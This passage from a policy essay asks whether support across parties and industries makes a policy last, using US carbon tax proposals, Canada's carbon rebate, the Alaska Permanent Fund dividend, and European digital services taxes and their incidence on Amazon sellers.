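In 2016, Washington's voters had rejected Initiative 732, a carbon tax that also started at $15 a ton but could have risen to $100, with the revenue used to cut other taxes. The oil industry spent only $260,000 against it, and the industry's regional lobby took no position. This could mean that oil companies mind a tax less when the government returns the money. It could also mean that they saw no need to fight, because many environmental and progressive groups already opposed the measure. The 2018 initiative had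 those groups' support, and a poll that October found half of the respondents in favor.

BP's later conduct counts against the simplest charge of hypocrisy. In early 2020 it campaigned publicly for a state bill to cap emissions and sell pollution allowances, as The Chronicle's *New BP ad campaign calls on Washington Legislature to put a price* reported. The legislature passed such a cap in 2021 with BP's support. BP had objected to the terms of the 2018 fee, but it backed a price it would have to pay when legislators offered terms that suited it better.

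### The missing Republicans

The Council's coalition lacked the Republican officeholders whose votes the plan needed. Baker, Shultz and Paulson had all left office.

In 2018, legislators wrote a carbon dividend bill separate from the Council's plan. NRDC's *A New Bi-Partisan Congressional Initiative on Climate Change* (2018) lists three Democrats and two Republicans who introduced it in the House, and a Republican senator joined a Democrat on a similar Senate bill. Only the Democrats stayed on as sponsors of later versions.

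| Year | Cosponsors of the House bill | Republicans among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 86 | 1 |
| 2021 | 95 | 0 |
| 2023 | 32 | 0 |

The figures come from ProPublica's *Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act of 2019* (2019), its page for the 2021 bill, and AIP's *Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act* (2023). Cosponsoring a bill that will not reach the floor commits a member of Congress to little, which makes the absence of Republican cosponsors more striking.

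Republicans also voted on the principle when House leaders brought up a resolution condemning carbon taxes in 2016, 2018 and 2024. No Republican opposed it in 2016. Six did in 2018, including only four of the 43 Republicans in the House's bipartisan Climate Solutions Caucus, according to Inside Climate News' *House Votes to Denounce Carbon Taxes. Where Was the Climate Solutions Caucus?*. In March 2024 only one Republican, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, opposed it, as the Washington Examiner's *All but one House Republican votes to condemn carbon tax* reported. Ten Democrats voted for it that year.

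Republican voters had seemed more supportive. A Yale survey from around 2018 found that 56 percent of them supported requiring fossil fuel companies to pay a carbon tax, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Resolution vote shows Republican shift on carbon taxes*. A poll that the Council released in 2020 found that Republicans supported carbon dividends by two to one. But the Yale question was about a tax on fossil fuel companies, and the Council was promoting its own plan. Republican politicians may have judged, as McCoy did, that support would shrink once an opponent called the policy a tax on all Americans. Canada's experience tested that prediction.

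### Canada's tax and rebate

From April 2019, Canada's Liberal government charged for the carbon in fuel in provinces without an adequate carbon price of their own. It returned about 90 percent of the revenue to households in the province where it collected the money. Large industrial emitters paid under a separate system.

| From April | Canadian dollars per metric ton | What happened around then |
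|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 | The charge begins in four provinces |
| 2020 | 30 | Alberta has joined the system |
| 2021 | 40 | The Supreme Court has upheld the law |
| 2022 | 50 | Pierre Poilievre becomes Conservative leader |
| 2023 | 65 | The government suspends the charge on heating oil |
| 2024 | 80 | Seven of the ten premiers oppose the increase |
| 2025 | 0 | The consumer charge ends |

The rebate grew along with the charge. A family of four in Ontario received 307 Canadian dollars for the first year and 1,120 for the year that began in April 2024.

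The Liberals said that eight out of ten families got back more than they paid. The Parliamentary Budget Officer, an independent official who estimates the cost of policies, agreed that most households gained if only the charge and the rebate were counted. His office also estimated that the policy would lower wages and investment income, and that most households would lose by 2030 once these effects were included. The Conservatives quoted this loss, while the Liberals quoted the gain. In 2024 the office admitted that it had overstated the wider losses by mistakenly including the price on industry.

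The rivals had briefly agreed on the principle. The Conservatives fought the 2021 election with their own consumer carbon price, which would have credited the money to personal accounts for low-carbon purchases. They lost, changed leaders, and under Poilievre campaigned to "axe the tax". The Liberals weakened their own case in October 2023 by suspending the charge on home heating oil for three years, which mainly helped the Atlantic provinces. It was hard to explain why these families needed an exemption if the rebate already left most families better off.

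Mark Carney had long supported carbon pricing, but on his first day as prime minister in March 2025 he cut the consumer charge to zero from 1 April, saying it had become too divisive. Households received a last rebate in April, and the Liberals won the election a few days later. British Columbia, where a center-right government had introduced a carbon tax in 2008, also ended the consumer part of its tax on 1 April.

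By the spring of 2025, Canada's two main parties agreed again, this time on repeal. Both were trying to win the same voters, so their agreement suggests that most of those voters did not feel they were gaining, whatever the budget office calculated. It is poor evidence that the policy had failed on its merits.

Ottawa kept the carbon price on industrial emitters. In November 2025 the federal government and Alberta agreed to work toward an effective industrial price of at least 130 Canadian dollars a ton in the province. The Baker-Shultz plan assumed that a dividend would protect the tax, but the part of Canada's system that lasted sent no checks to households.

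### The Swiss levy and what people notice

Switzerland has returned carbon revenue to its residents for longer than Canada did, and has charged a higher carbon price. The Swiss rate was $101 a ton and Canada's fuel charge was $32, according to World Bank figures from April 2021 reproduced in a Los Altos, California, city council document. The Swiss levy began in 2008 and rose to 120 francs in 2022.

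Its design makes it less conspicuous. It applies to heating oil and natural gas, but not to gasoline or diesel, so drivers never see it at the pump. The government returns about two thirds of the revenue and spends most of the rest on making buildings more efficient. Residents get equal amounts as a deduction from their health insurance premiums, and companies get a share in proportion to their payroll. Swiss voters have tolerated this arrangement, but in June 2021 they narrowly rejected a law that would have raised the maximum rate and added a charge on air tickets.

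Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022), in *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing*, examined whether the rebates in Canada and Switzerland made people more favorable to the tax. They surveyed the same panel of Canadians five times, before, during and after the introduction of the federal charge, and ran a separate large survey in Switzerland. Few people in either country knew about the rebate, and respondents substantially underestimated how much they received.

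The researchers then told some respondents the true amount of their own household's rebate. In Switzerland this raised support modestly. In Canada it did not raise support and may have reduced it, especially among Conservative voters. In both countries, party loyalty shaped people's views of the rebate more than financial interest did.

The Canadian surveys date from the first years of the policy, when the rebate was small, so they do not cover reactions to the larger payments of 2024. Still, telling people the facts did not win them over, so poor publicity alone is unlikely to explain the outcome. The larger payments did not save the policy either. Alaska's popular dividend has an advantage that a carbon dividend cannot have, because residents do not pay a visible charge to fund it.

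### Cheap talk, a trade, or a good design

ExxonMobil's support is best explained as talk that committed it to little. Its enthusiasm rose when a stricter rule seemed likely and faded when that threat passed, and no account describes it making much effort to get a bill through Congress. BP's conduct looks more like a trade. It opposed a carbon price that left other regulations in place, and later supported a different one that it would also have to pay. The economists had no comparable stake, and their endorsement remains good evidence that the tax would cut emissions cheaply.

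The arithmetic of carbon dividends worked, and Canada collected the charge and paid the rebates for six years. But a sound design also has to be acceptable to the camps that are supposed to back it, and most of the opposing camp's elected politicians had never backed this one. The Council treated the retired Republicans, companies and economists it had assembled as representative of the right.

Lawmakers have since pursued parts of the deal separately. Windorf and Ye (2026) found in *Carbon Pricing Proposals in the 119th Congress* that 14 states had carbon pricing policies but that Congress had never enacted a federal one. C2ES, the research group that published their factsheet, saw no clear momentum behind any of the eight proposals then before Congress. Davidson (2025) reported in *Democrats look to revive carbon border fee talks* that Democrats reintroduced a bill in December 2025 that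 would charge both foreign and domestic polluters. The Republican senators Bill Cassidy and Lindsey Graham have proposed a fee on foreign emissions only, which is the plan's import charge without its domestic tax. The Council's posts in the summer of 2026 were about trade, critical minerals and AI.

The regulatory rollback happened without a carbon tax. In February 2026 the Trump administration repealed the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the basis for the main federal climate rules. An oil company that had supported a carbon tax to get rid of those rules then had little left to gain from the tax.

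## Does support from all sides make a policy last? The Alaska Permanent Fund

Canada ended its carbon rebates after six years. Alaska has sent its residents a dividend every year since 1982, under Republican and Democratic governors. The money comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund, which the state built up from oil revenue.

The fund may have lasted because both left and right can support it, because people would fight to keep their payments, or because the law makes it hard to change. Research on American laws supports the last two explanations more than the first.

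### Do bipartisan laws last longer?

During the 2009 health care debate, Max Baucus, the Democrat who led the Senate Finance Committee, spent months seeking Republican votes. He argued that a bipartisan law would be "more durable, long-lasting" and that its mistakes would be easier to fix. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who reports this argument in *The bipartisan sustainability meme*, thought the claim plausible but found no evidence for it.

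The leading study at the time, Maltzman and Shipan's *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), examined which significant federal laws Congress later amended. Congress was more likely to amend a law if control of the government was split between the parties when it passed, or if the House and Senate were far apart ideologically. Laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified ones. Maltzman and Shipan argue that a unified coalition can protect the policy it prefers from later change.

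One of their results seems to support Baucus, because Congress also amended laws more often if they had passed narrowly. But Nyhan points out in *Are bipartisan policies more sustainable?* that they measured narrowness by the share of legislators who voted yes in whichever chamber had the closer vote, which depends on the size of the majority party as well as on minority support. A bill with 60 Senate votes needed at least one from outside the majority party when Democrats held 59 seats in 2009, but at least ten when Republicans held 50 in early 2001. When Nyhan asked about this, Shipan reran the analysis using the number of minority-party votes against each bill and found no statistically significant effect.

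The reanalysis was preliminary, and its non-significant result doesn't rule out an effect. An effect would also be hard to detect because majority parties in Congress rarely pass major laws without some support from the other side, which leaves few purely partisan laws for comparison.

Amendment is also a poor measure of a law's failure, since Congress can amend a law to strengthen it. Governments kept tightening the Montreal Protocol, so by this measure it would be one of the least durable agreements of its time. Baucus wanted a law that Congress could correct.

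Repeal is a clearer sign that a law has failed to last. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, found 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 per two-year Congress. Repeals were more likely when the majority party was united, and when it had just won both chambers after a long time in the minority. In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa found that one party's control of the whole government only weakly predicted repeal. He also found that most repeals happen within ten years of a law's passage, and found little evidence that lawmakers repeal laws because they work badly.

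If Ragusa is right about motives, a law's survival is weak evidence that it was well designed, because bad laws survive when no united party tries to repeal them, and a party that campaigned against a good law can repeal it.

His theory doesn't settle whether bipartisan laws should last longer. He argues that parties defend the laws voters associate with them, partly to deny their rivals a victory. Both parties might therefore defend a law they passed together, or neither might, because neither would lose much of its reputation if the law disappeared.

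The best evidence for Baucus's view concerns government agencies. Lewis (2002) found that 62 percent of the agencies created after 1946 had been terminated by 1997, and that the risk of termination rose when an agency's opponents gained power. A policy that nobody opposes should therefore be more likely to last. However, early supporters can become opponents, as Canada's Conservatives did over consumer carbon pricing.

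Policies with narrow support can last too. Among US state referendums since 1900 that came within 2.5 points of the threshold, just under 80 percent of the policies that barely passed were in place a century later, compared with just under 40 percent of those that barely failed.

### Laws that lost their defenders

Eric Patashnik, a political scientist who studies what happens to reforms after they pass, argues that whether a reform lasts depends on who benefits from it. Government Executive's *The Vulnerability of 'Reform'* (2010) reports three of his examples. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 lowered rates for millions of people, but they never formed a strong enough constituency to stop special interests from winning back their exemptions. A 1996 law cut farm subsidies, but the cuts ended when the farm economy got worse. The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 expanded health insurance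 for older people, but Congress repealed it after 16 months, partly because the government had begun collecting taxes for the program before it paid the benefits.

All three laws needed support from both parties, because in each case a president of one party signed a bill that had passed at least one chamber controlled by the other. The Affordable Care Act, the health care law that came out of the 2009 debate, has done better despite having no Republican support. Republicans campaigned against it for years and won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2016, but managed only to cut the penalty for being uninsured to zero. Ragusa expects people to fight harder to keep a benefit than they would to get it.

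Patashnik chose his examples to warn supporters of health care reform, so the examples don't establish how often bipartisan laws erode. But they show that votes from both parties are not enough to make a law last when nobody has a strong reason to defend it. Almost everyone in Alaska has a strong reason to defend the Permanent Fund.

### An equal check for nearly everyone

Oil companies pay Alaska royalties for the oil they take from state land. In 1976, voters approved an amendment to the state constitution that puts at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a permanent fund. The state may spend the fund's earnings but must keep the principal invested.

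The legislature created the dividend in 1980, in a law separate from the amendment, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*. Payments were meant to rise with length of residence, with each adult getting $50 for every year lived in Alaska since it became a state in 1959. Someone who had lived there for one year would have received $50, and someone who had lived there since statehood would have received $1,050.

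The lawsuit *Zobel v. Williams* stopped the payments before they began, and in 1982 the US Supreme Court ruled the law unconstitutional. The legislature had already responded to the case by authorizing equal payments to everyone who had lived in the state for six months. The state sent out the first checks, for $1,000 each, on 14 June 1982. In 1989 legislators again tried to exclude newcomers, by requiring two years of residence, but a state court struck that down too and the requirement became one year.

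Legislators twice preferred plans that favored established residents, and litigation pushed them toward paying newcomers the same dividend as everyone else. So the broad, equal payment was not a compromise between rival camps.

Alaskans also know about the payment, unlike many of the Canadians and Swiss who received carbon rebates, because they have to apply for it every year. The Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* shows 666,213 applications for 2024, equal to about 90 percent of the population, and 624,489 payments. The Petersburg Pilot's *Application period open for 43rd year of Permanent Fund dividends* (2024) reported that almost 110,000 people applied in the first eight days of that year. Someone who collected every dividend from 1982 to 2024 would have received $52,831.

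The left and the right can like this arrangement for different reasons. People on the left may value the dividend because it gives everyone an equal share of public wealth and matters most to the poorest, while those on the right may like that politicians don't get to spend the money. This incompletely theorized agreement leaves open how much of the fund's income should go to residents and how much to the government.

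### The legislature is the one that is bound

The Permanent Fund did not make any oil company pay more. The companies already owed the royalties, and the amendment only determined what the state would do with some of that money. The companies had little reason to fight it, so their acceptance would not have shown much.

The amendment did bind the state's own politicians, who could no longer spend the money as it arrived. Their handling of the unprotected money suggests that they would otherwise have spent much of the protected money, so the amendment probably has depth.

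The protection is incomplete because the principal loses value when prices rise unless the state adds money to it. The fund earned $8.2 billion in the fiscal year that ended in 2026, but for the second year in a row the state moved no earnings into the protected principal to offset inflation, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026). At 3 percent inflation, a fixed sum buys about 6 percent less after two years. Royalties still add to the principal, so the actual loss is smaller.

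The dividend has much less protection than the principal. For decades, the state calculated it with a formula based on the fund's average income over five years. Poor investment returns cut the dividend from $1,964 in 2000 to $846 in 2005, without any politician having to choose the new figure.

That changed when the state ran short of money. In 2015, the dividend was a record $2,072, despite very low oil prices and a state budget deficit (Juneau Empire, *Amid budget deficit, a record PFD*, 2015). The next year, Governor Bill Walker used his veto to reduce the payment to $1,022, and the total cost dropped from $1.33 billion to $652 million. The state's supreme court upheld the reduction in 2017, so the dividend now depends on the annual budget. Since 2018, the state has also drawn a percentage of the fund's value each year, which it can spend on public services as well as dividends.

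| Year | Payment per person | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | The state makes the first payment |
| 1984 | $331 | The payment is the smallest in dollars |
| 2000 | $1,964 | The payment peaks before a five-year fall |
| 2005 | $846 | The fall ends |
| 2015 | $2,072 | The state pays a record amount despite a deficit |
| 2016 | $1,022 | The governor's veto reduces the payment |
| 2022 | $3,284 | The total includes $662 of energy relief |
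| 2023 | $1,312 | Legislators add no energy relief |
| 2024 | $1,702 | The total includes $298 of energy relief |
| 2025 | $1,000 | Legislators reject a far larger dividend |
| 2026 | $1,200 | The total includes $200 of energy relief |

The amounts up to 2024 come from the Department of Revenue, and the energy relief figures for 2022 and 2024 come from the tax software company TaxSlayer Pro. The 2026 figure comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

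### An argument over the split

In 2025, Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed a dividend of about $3,900, but legislators approved $1,000, the smallest in the state's history after inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The state had paid the same amount in 1982, and prices had more than tripled by 2025. In 2026, the legislature again set the dividend at $1,000, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

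The two proposals for 2025 were far apart because the fund now pays for much of the state government. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) reports that the fund was worth $91.9 billion in 2026 and sent the state $3.8 billion, about two thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue, so the total must have been about $5.7 billion. A dividend of $3,900 for 600,000 people would cost about $2.3 billion, while one of $1,000 would cost $600 million. The difference is about 30 percent of unrestricted revenue, and Alaska has no state income tax that could easily cover it.

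Reducing the dividend is similar to charging every resident the same tax. If the state cuts it by $1,000, a person with an income of $20,000 loses 5 percent of that income, and a person with $200,000 loses half a percent. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, objects to the cuts because they make it harder for middle- and lower-income families to pay their bills. He notes that in 2024 the middle fifth of American households received about $1,300 on average from interest, dividends, rent and other property. A family of four in Alaska received $4,800 from the state in 2026. But a poor family may also depend on the schools and health care that money not paid out as dividends helps to fund, so the effect of a cut depends on what the state does with the money it saves.

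Alaska's politicians still agree on the fund and on paying some kind of dividend, but not on how large it should be. Stix and Maas warned that such coalitions can split over a new question, and this one split over what to do when oil money no longer covered the budget. The agreement has not collapsed, because even the legislators who wanted the money chose to shrink the dividend instead of abolishing it. But Alaskans who had counted on the old formula got far less than the agreement seemed to promise.

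### If the state had not owned the oil

Alaska's politicians could set up the fund without taking anything from a private owner. A government that wants a stake in private companies has to buy the shares, take them by law or persuade the companies to give them up. Taxpayers bear the cost of buying shares and existing shareholders bear the cost of a taking, so either group has a reason to organize against the fund from the start. Alaska had no such opponents. Even a voluntary gift would dilute the other shareholders, who might ask what the company was getting in return.

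The order of costs and benefits would also be worse. Alaskans gave up some public spending that few would have noticed, and six years later they received $1,000 each. A fund that must first acquire its assets would impose a visible loss before it paid anyone, much like the Medicare law that Congress repealed after 16 months. The risk of repeal would be highest in the fund's first ten years, when the payments would probably be small.

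Size is another difference. Alaska's fund holds about $124,000 for each resident. A national fund with as much per person would need about $42 trillion, roughly six times what Sanders proposes to raise from AI companies. Alaska's fund began with a deposit of $734,000 and grew through decades of royalties and investment returns, and it had a small population to pay.

Legal protection would also be harder to get for a national fund. Alaska's voters protected the principal by approving one amendment to their state constitution. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs approval from two thirds of each chamber of Congress and then three quarters of the states. Supporters of a national fund would probably have to rely on an ordinary law, and a later Congress could change that law or spend the money.

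The last difference is what the fund owns. Alaska's royalties come from oil, but the fund invests them in a wide mix of shares, real estate and bonds, so it could support a record dividend in 2015 while the oil industry was in a slump. Payments from a fund that held only AI companies' shares would fall when those companies did badly. If AI companies make up a large part of the economy by then, residents might be losing jobs and savings at the same time.

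## Who pays when technology companies accept a new tax? Digital services taxes

Alaska could save its oil money because the state owned the oil. Countries whose residents use Google, Amazon and Facebook do not own the companies and had little right to tax most of their profits. Some governments responded with a digital services tax, a percentage of the revenue that large technology firms earn from users in the country.

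Parties of the left and right supported digital services taxes in Europe, while both Democrats and Republicans opposed them in Washington. The technology companies also opposed them, but endorsed an international agreement that would have let more countries tax a share of their profits.

### Profits in one country, users in another

Since 1928, tax treaties have generally let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a physical presence there, such as an office or a factory. *Taxing Cross-Border Services* (Hebous, Crowley and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, explains why this rule no longer works well. A company can sell advertising aimed at French users from an office in Ireland. Even if it has a French subsidiary, the subsidiary may pay another part of the group for software or a brand, which reduces the profit left in France.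 Tax officials struggle to challenge the price because there are few comparable sales.

In 2018, the European Commission estimated that digital businesses faced an effective tax rate of 9.5 percent, compared with 23.2 percent for traditional ones. The figures came from a model of hypothetical investments, not tax returns, so they reflect the tax rules and may differ from what any particular company paid.

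A tax on revenue avoids both problems, because a company can move profits between subsidiaries far more easily than it can move its users. France and Britain chose similar designs.

| | France | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 3% of revenue | 2% of revenue |
| Minimum worldwide revenue | €750 million | £500 million |
| Minimum domestic revenue | €25 million | £25 million |
| Services | Online advertising, sales of user data, marketplaces and other intermediaries | Social media, search engines, online marketplaces |
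| Start | Law passed in July 2019; collection from December 2020 after a suspension | April 2020 |

In both countries, a marketplace pays the tax on the fees it charges sellers, not on the value of the goods. A retailer that sells its own stock online doesn't pay the tax on those sales. Amazon does both, so the tax covers only part of what it earns from shoppers.

The 3 percent tax applies to revenue, so it takes a larger share of profit from platforms with higher costs. Suppose two platforms each have €100 million of taxable revenue in France, so each owes €3 million. A search engine with a profit of €30 million would pay a tenth of it, while a hotel booking platform with a profit of €5 million would pay 60 percent. A platform with the same revenue but a profit below €3 million would owe more than its entire profit.

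The burden grows when several taxed companies handle parts of the same purchase, since each pays on its own revenue. In a stylized travel example from Cole's *Taxing the Matchmakers*, a 3 percent tax takes about 39 percent of the businesses' combined income. The Tax Foundation, which published the paper, is a think tank critical of these taxes.

Britain has a partial remedy. A company with a profit margin below 2.5 percent can choose to pay 80 percent of its profit instead of 2 percent of its revenue. A marketplace with £100 million of taxable revenue and £1 million of profit could pay £800,000 instead of £2 million. This stops the tax from exceeding the profit, but 80 percent is still a very high rate.

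### The deal the companies preferred

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has worked on these problems since 2013. In October 2021, more than 130 governments agreed on the outline of a two-part deal. One part was a minimum tax of 15 percent on large multinationals, which Britain, the EU countries and many others have since introduced. The other, called Pillar One, would change where companies pay tax. For companies with revenue above €20 billion, it would let the countries where their customers live tax a quarter of any profit above a 10 percent margin. In return, governments would abolish their digital services taxes.

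Google, Amazon and Facebook all welcomed the plan in June 2021, when the finance ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, backed an early version. Nick Clegg, then a senior Facebook executive, said the company recognized that the plan could mean paying more tax, and in different places. But in August 2019, representatives of all three companies had testified in Washington against the French tax.

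An invented example shows why a company might prefer Pillar One to a digital services tax. Suppose a company has €100 billion in revenue and €25 billion in profit, and makes 4 percent of its sales, or €4 billion, in one European country. Under Pillar One, €15 billion of the profit is above the 10 percent margin. A quarter of that is €3.75 billion, and the country's 4 percent share is €150 million. At a tax rate of 25 percent, the company pays €37.5 million there. A 3 percent digital services tax on the same sales would cost it €120 million.

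The company could also get most of the €37.5 million back. If its home country taxed profits at 21 percent and stopped taxing the €150 million, the company would save €31.5 million there, and its total tax would rise by only €6 million. So Pillar One would mostly move tax revenue from one government to another, while a digital services tax adds to the taxes a company already pays.

Amazon had even less to lose because its margin was about 6 percent in 2020, so the formula would not have covered the company as a whole. Negotiators did discuss covering its more profitable cloud computing business separately.

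The companies nevertheless had a good case for a common rule. A tax on profit above a threshold spares businesses that make little money. A single formula also reduces the risk that two countries tax the same income. Tax treaties normally prevent this, but governments write digital services taxes to fall outside them. Each national tax also requires a company to work out where its users are under that country's own rules. Many of the companies' critics accept this case. The UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025) calls Britain's tax an interim measure and promises to remove it once an international solution is in place.

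It is harder to tell whether the companies wanted to pay or to delay. Pillar One needed a treaty, and the text that negotiators published in 2023 gave countries points based on where the covered companies had their headquarters. Countries with at least 600 of the 999 points had to ratify the treaty. The United States had 486, so the treaty could not take effect without American approval, which normally requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump declared that the OECD deal had no force in the United States unless Congress acted. Hebous and colleagues describe Pillar One as stalled and say it is highly uncertain that enough countries will ratify it. The companies therefore risked little by endorsing it, much as ExxonMobil did when it endorsed a carbon tax that had almost no chance of passing.

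But France and Britain kept collecting their digital services taxes during the long treaty negotiations, so the technology companies would have gained from a quick deal. Their endorsement was probably sincere support for a cheaper and more predictable tax. It is poor evidence that they were willing to pay much more overall.

### Who bore the tax

Economists disagree about how a platform should respond to a tax on its revenue. If showing one more advertisement costs almost nothing, a company that wants the most profit already charges the price that brings in the most revenue. A 3 percent tax leaves it with 97 percent of whatever it earns, so the same price is still best and the company bears the whole tax. If each sale has a cost, the tax gives the company a reason to charge more. A service that costs €5 to provide, for example, now needs a price of about €5.15 to break even. This reasoning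 suggests that Google would bear more of a tax on search advertising than Amazon would of a tax on storing and delivering parcels. Competition between platforms can change both results.

In practice, Amazon and Google both added charges. Tax Notes' *Amazon Hikes Seller Fees in Wake of French Digital Tax* (2019) reports that Amazon told its French sellers it would raise their fees by 3 percent because of the new tax. On a €20 item with a typical fee of 15 percent, this adds 9 cents to a €3 fee. The Tax Foundation's *Who Will Ultimately Pay the UK Digital Services Tax* reports that Amazon announced a 2 percent rise for British sellers the following year. Google lists surcharges on advertising in several countries.

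| Country | Tax rate | Google's surcharge on advertising | Amazon's fees for storage and delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 5% | 5% | Not studied |
| France | 3% | 2% | Rose by the full tax |
| Italy | 3% | 2.5% | Rose slightly, possibly by chance |
| Spain | 3% | 3% | Rose by the full tax |
| United Kingdom | 2% | 2% | Rose by more than the tax |

Google's surcharges don't prove that advertisers paid the tax. Google sells much of its advertising by auction, so an advertiser willing to pay £1 for a click, including the surcharge, can lower its bid to 98 pence. Google would then collect the surcharge but lose about as much in lower bids.

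The evidence on Amazon is better. Muddasani and Langenmayr (2025), in *Navigating the Amazon*, collected data on the fees that Amazon charged other sellers for storing, packing and delivering their goods in five countries between December 2017 and February 2022. All of the countries except Germany introduced a tax during that time. The last column of the table gives their estimates. On average, the fees rose by about half of the tax, but the increase varied widely between countries. In a later version, Langenmayr and Muddasani (2026) conclude that in most countries the fees rose by roughly the full amount of the tax.

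They also compared the prices of identical products sold by outside sellers, whose fees Amazon had raised, and by Amazon itself, whose own sales the tax does not cover. After the tax began, the outside sellers' prices rose by between 0.8 and 2.6 percent relative to Amazon's. That was 25 to 53 cents on a typical product in France and 12 to 25 pence in Britain. In France, Spain and Britain, the extra amount shoppers paid was between 1.1 and 2.7 times what the government received from the tax.

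The researchers found no effect on book prices in France and Spain, where laws restricting discounts on new books made it hard for sellers to raise prices in response to the fee. They did find one in Britain, which does not regulate book prices, and this contrast makes the result more convincing.

The highest estimates deserve some caution. The researchers suggest that prices rose by more than the tax because of rounding, changes in other fees and sellers' pricing strategies. But Britain's tax started on 1 April 2020, nine days after the first pandemic lockdown was announced, and the lockdown may have affected small sellers' prices differently from Amazon's. The study also covers only Amazon, so it provides little evidence about Google or Facebook.

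A widely cited French estimate is weaker evidence because it is a forecast paid for by an opponent of the tax. It predicted that consumers would bear 55 percent of the tax, businesses that use the platforms 40 percent, and the large internet companies only 5 percent. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Facebook's owner, Meta, commissioned it before the tax took effect. The forecast roughly matches what happened at Amazon.

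Hebous and colleagues studied trade between countries from 2005 to 2023 and found that imports of digital services fell, relative to other services, in countries that adopted a digital services tax. That would happen if users faced higher prices and bought less. Neither this result nor a later trade study, *The potential impact of fiscal rule changes on digital products trade* (2026), shows who ultimately bore the tax.

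The companies had reasons to fight the tax hard even if they could pass on much of its cost. Higher prices lose them customers, the rate can go up, and other governments can copy the tax. Amazon's opposition is especially hard to explain by self-interest alone, because the tax raised the costs of sellers who compete with its own retail business. Under Kennard's model of regulation, that is a possible gain for Amazon. Amazon may have opposed the tax because it earns so much from those sellers, who sold $480 billion of goods on its platform worldwide in 2023, more than twice what Amazon sold itself.

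### What Britain collected

Receipts from Britain's digital services tax rose from £380 million in 2021–22 to £576 million, £678 million and then £808 million in 2024–25, according to the UK government. They reached £944 million in 2025–26, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026), which implies roughly £47 billion of taxable revenue at the 2 percent rate. The 2021–22 figure was almost 40 percent above the original forecast, partly because the forecasters had allowed for avoidance that tax officials say they have not found.

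Only 18 groups paid the UK digital services tax in its first year, and five of them paid about 90 percent of the total. By 2025–26 there were 32 payers, up from 28 a year earlier, and a larger share of them came from outside the United States, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Share of Non-US Companies Paying UK Digital Services Tax Rises* (2026). This shift weakens the complaint that the tax singles out American firms, but if payments are still as concentrated as in the first year, a few very large companies supply most of the money.

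The UK government thinks the tax has had a limited effect on the wider market. It notes that between 2019 and 2024 the share of people using social media rose from 88 to 96 percent, and the share using online marketplaces from 81 to 90 percent. It concedes that this growth is not conclusive, and social media use is especially weak evidence because users don't pay for it. If advertisers bore the tax, it would show up in the prices of what they advertise.

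### Tariffs and retreats

The United States treated these taxes as a trade dispute from the start. In July 2020, during Trump's first term, the US Trade Representative announced tariffs of 25 percent on some French exports, but repeatedly delayed them. In January 2021, it also found against Britain's tax. That June, the Biden administration prepared tariffs against six countries and immediately suspended them. In October 2021, the United States agreed to drop its tariff threats against Austria, France, Italy, Spain and Britain, and the five countries agreed to let companies count some of their digital services tax payments toward what they would later owe under Pillar One.

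In June 2024, Canada passed a 3 percent tax without waiting for Pillar One. It applied to revenue going back to the start of 2022, and the first payment was due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada. On 29 June, the Canadian government announced that it would withdraw the tax, and the talks resumed.

Canada's retreat is weak evidence of whether the tax was a good one. Its Parliamentary Budget Officer had expected the tax to raise about 7.2 billion Canadian dollars over five years, or 1.4 billion a year. Canada sold the United States more than 500 billion dollars of goods in 2024. A tariff that cut those sales by only 1 percent would have cost exporters more than 5 billion dollars in revenue, so even a small chance of such a tariff was a strong reason to give in.

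Trump went further in 2026, threatening Britain with a "big tariff" in April (Lacey 2026, *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*). In June he threatened a 100 percent tariff on French wine and champagne, then threatened the same tariff on exports from any country that taxed American digital companies (CBS News, *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*). By August, Britain had signaled that it might reconsider its digital services tax, after the administration warned that the threat was "not a bluff" (Ventura 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*).

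The European Union moved the other way in November 2026, when António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, proposed an EU-wide tax on large technology companies to help break a deadlock over the EU's next long-term budget (Euronews, *EU budget*, 2026). The draft would impose a 3 percent tax on companies with more than €750 million in worldwide revenue and at least €50 million from digital services in the EU, and negotiators aim to discuss the law in 2027 (EconoTimes, *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034*). CCIA urged leaders to reject the tax (Peters, *Digital Services Tax*, 2026).

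It is unclear how much an EU-wide digital levy would raise. Euronews' *EU-wide digital levy might generate up to €25bn annually* (2026) gives the upper estimate. Raising €25 billion at 3 percent would require more than €830 billion of taxable revenue, so the estimate must be based on a higher rate or a much broader tax. In 2018, the European Commission expected about €5 billion from a 3 percent tax with the same thresholds.

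On 4 December, Competition Commissioner Teresa Ribera called the tax small change for the technology giants and urged EU leaders not to give in to American pressure, according to the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. If Amazon's customers are typical, Europeans would pay much of the tax.

### Extending the tax to AI

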